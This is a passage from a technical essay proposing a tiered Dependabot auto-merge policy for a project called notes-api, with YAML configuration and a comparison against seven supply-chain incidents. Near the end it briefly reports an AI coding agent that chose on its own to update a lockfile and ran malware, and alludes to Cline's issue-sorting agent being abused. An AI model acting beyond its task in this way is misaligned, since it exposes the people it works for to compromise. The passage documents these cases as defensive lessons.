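Other projects combine waiting and merging more directly. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Dependency auto-merge policy* (2023), proposed in February 2023, long before the recent attacks, was to ignore releases less than three days old and merge the rest when their checks passed. According to Astronomer's *DAG Factory security*, the open-source project DAG Factory waits seven days before merging updates to GitHub Actions and to the hooks that run on developers' machines. InfoQ (2026) reports that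 GitHub regards a three-day wait as an emerging consensus.

### A tiered rule for notes-api

An update to notes-api should merge without a person only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Dependabot opened the proposal, and GitHub has verified its signature on every commit.
- The proposal changes only the manifest and the lockfile.
- The update is a patch or minor release.
- A malware scan and the required tests pass, in jobs with a read-only token and no secrets.
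- Every release that the lockfile gains is at least three days old, except the exact version that fixes a reviewed advisory.
- The lockfile gains no package that the project didn't already have.
- No package has gone from trusted publishing to a manual upload.

The last condition comes from the axios attack. Datadog Security Labs found that axios 1.14.0 came from the project's GitHub workflow through trusted publishing, while 1.14.1 came from a user's own session. The registry's public records showed the change.

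The remaining question for each update is when it merges and who decides:

| Decision | Updates |
|---|---|
| Merges alone, at once | A fix for a flaw that notes-api can reach, or might be able to, if the fixed release is three days old or someone other than the package's maintainers has confirmed the flaw |
| Merges alone, after three days | Routine patch and minor updates, and fixes for flaws that notes-api can't reach |
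| Needs a person | Major updates, anything that fails a condition above, and a new fix for a reachable flaw that only the package's maintainers have vouched for |
| An agent may prepare, but not merge | Code repairs for an update that breaks notes-api, and a replacement for a package with no fixed version |

A new fix that only the maintainers have vouched for should wait only a limited time before merging, because attackers may already be using the flaw. The person on call could have two hours to block it before it merges automatically. With the figures used earlier for the Fastify fix, keeping the old version for those two hours adds about $170 in risk. The delay also reduces the risk from a malicious release by about $15, since registries caught three of the ten malicious releases on Dreizler's list within two hours. The delay is worthwhile only if more than about one in 180 such fixes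 is malicious. A team that thinks fake advisories are rarer than that should set the limit to zero.

The agent works without the project's credentials, and a person has to approve any edits to tests, workflows or files such as AGENTS.md. An agent's approval never counts towards a merge, including on its own proposals.

Two short files set most of this up:

```yaml
# .github/dependabot.yml
version: 2
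updates:
  - package-ecosystem: npm
    directory: /
    open-pull-requests-limit: 20
    cooldown: {default-days: 3}
    schedule: {interval: daily}
```

```yaml
# .github/workflows/merge-updates.yml
on: pull_request
permissions: {contents: write, pull-requests: write}
jobs:
  switch-on:
    if: github.event.pull_request.user.login == 'dependabot[bot]'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: gh pr merge --auto --squash "$PR"
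        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          PR: ${{ github.event.pull_request.html_url }}
```

The job in the second file downloads no code and uses no third-party actions. It turns on auto-merge for every Dependabot proposal, so safety depends on two checks that the project must require: its tests and a script, here called `update-policy`, that applies the other conditions. The script passes if the proposal qualifies or a maintainer has approved it. It must run again at intervals so that a fix it has held back can merge on the third day. It must also come from the main branch, or someone could change the script in the proposal it is checking.

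The team has to write `update-policy` itself. The script has to identify security updates by comparing each proposal with the advisory database, as He and colleagues did, because Dependabot doesn't label them for ordinary readers. The team also needs to turn on security updates and install packages with `npm ci`, because the rule doesn't affect versions that the pipeline chooses as it runs.

### Seven incidents

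The table compares this rule with generator-jhipster's older rule, which merged any minor or patch update once the checks passed. The comparison assumes that the older rule has no cooldown, as in March 2026, that the tests pass, and that the package reaches the project through Dependabot.

| Incident | Merge minor and patch updates at once | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug | Merges the malware if Dependabot proposes it within two hours | Dependabot never proposes it |
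| axios | Merged the malware after 56 minutes | Dependabot never proposes it |
| LiteLLM's poisoned release | Merges the malware if Dependabot proposes it within 40 minutes | Dependabot never proposes it |
| edwards25519 | Merges the fix at once | Merges the fix after three days in most projects |
| React flaw | Merges the fix at once | Merges the fix within two hours of the proposal |
| XZ | Merges the backdoor | Merges the backdoor three days later |
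| Cline's unauthorised release | Merges it if Dependabot proposes it within eight hours | Dependabot never proposes it |

The tiered rule keeps out four of the five unauthorised releases, and the three-day wait alone is enough for all four. The conditions on new packages and publishing methods would each have given another reason to stop the axios release, but they don't change the outcome in any of the seven cases. A team with little time would get almost the same results from Dependabot's defaults, with security updates turned on and tests required. The extra conditions guard against attackers who learn to outlast the wait or imitate a fix. The result also makes the rule look better than it should, because the rule draws on lessons from these same incidents.

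edwards25519 shows a smaller gain. Most affected projects get the fix quietly with their routine updates, and nobody has to investigate. In the few programs that call the flawed function, the update counts as urgent.

For the React flaw, GitHub's review of the advisory matters more than the two-hour limit, because the review could have lasted longer than the few hours before attackers began trying to exploit the flaw. A developer who read the announcement and updated by hand could have been faster than either rule.

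Neither rule would have stopped the XZ backdoor, because it stayed hidden for five weeks. Most servers also get XZ from their operating system, where a rule about a project's lockfile would not apply.

### Code that runs without a merge

Some attacks succeed before any merge rule takes effect. In April 2026, attackers compromised the Docker image of KICS, a security scanner. GitGuardian reports that at one victim, Dependabot picked up the malicious image during an automated update, and the pipeline ran it with access to the repository's secrets. Refusing to merge the update would not have stopped the attack. The only condition for notes-api that would have helped is the one that keeps secrets out of the test jobs.

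GitGuardian also found cases in the Trivy attack where Renovate replaced the pinned commit of an action with a malicious one while the version stayed the same. The projects had pinned the action to prevent such changes. A person should therefore always review a bot's proposal to change a commit without changing the version, and Renovate has a setting that disables these proposals.

Agents can bypass the rule too. During the LiteLLM attack, an AI coding agent decided to update an experimental project's lockfile, and in doing so downloaded and ran the malware. The company's monitoring didn't cover the project, and people noticed only because the computer was unusually busy. A minimum release age in every package manager on the machine would have prevented the installation, unless the agent had overridden it. The same setting would protect developers who install Cline's command-line tool by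 hand, but Cline's maintainers needed restrictions on their issue-sorting agent instead.

### What the rule costs

Security fixes should take up little of the team's time. If notes-api receives 200 proposals a year and 6.9% are security updates, as in He and colleagues' data, that is about 14 fixes, and some will merge automatically. Major updates will probably need more attention, as they did before.

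A wrong "unreachable" verdict leaves a real flaw open for up to three more days. That costs about $5,900 on the earlier estimate for an internet-facing flaw, which would cancel the savings from many correct delays. A team that doesn't trust its reachability tool should treat every security fix as reachable.

The condition on new packages is the most likely to hold back good updates, because legitimate updates add transitive dependencies too. GOV.UK's experience shows how one strict condition can stop almost all automatic merging. The team could run `update-policy` for a month without making it compulsory and count how many good updates each condition would have held back. If the new-package condition stops a large share of them, the team could apply it only to packages less than a month old. That would still cover plain-crypto-js, which was less than a day old when it became a dependency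 of axios.
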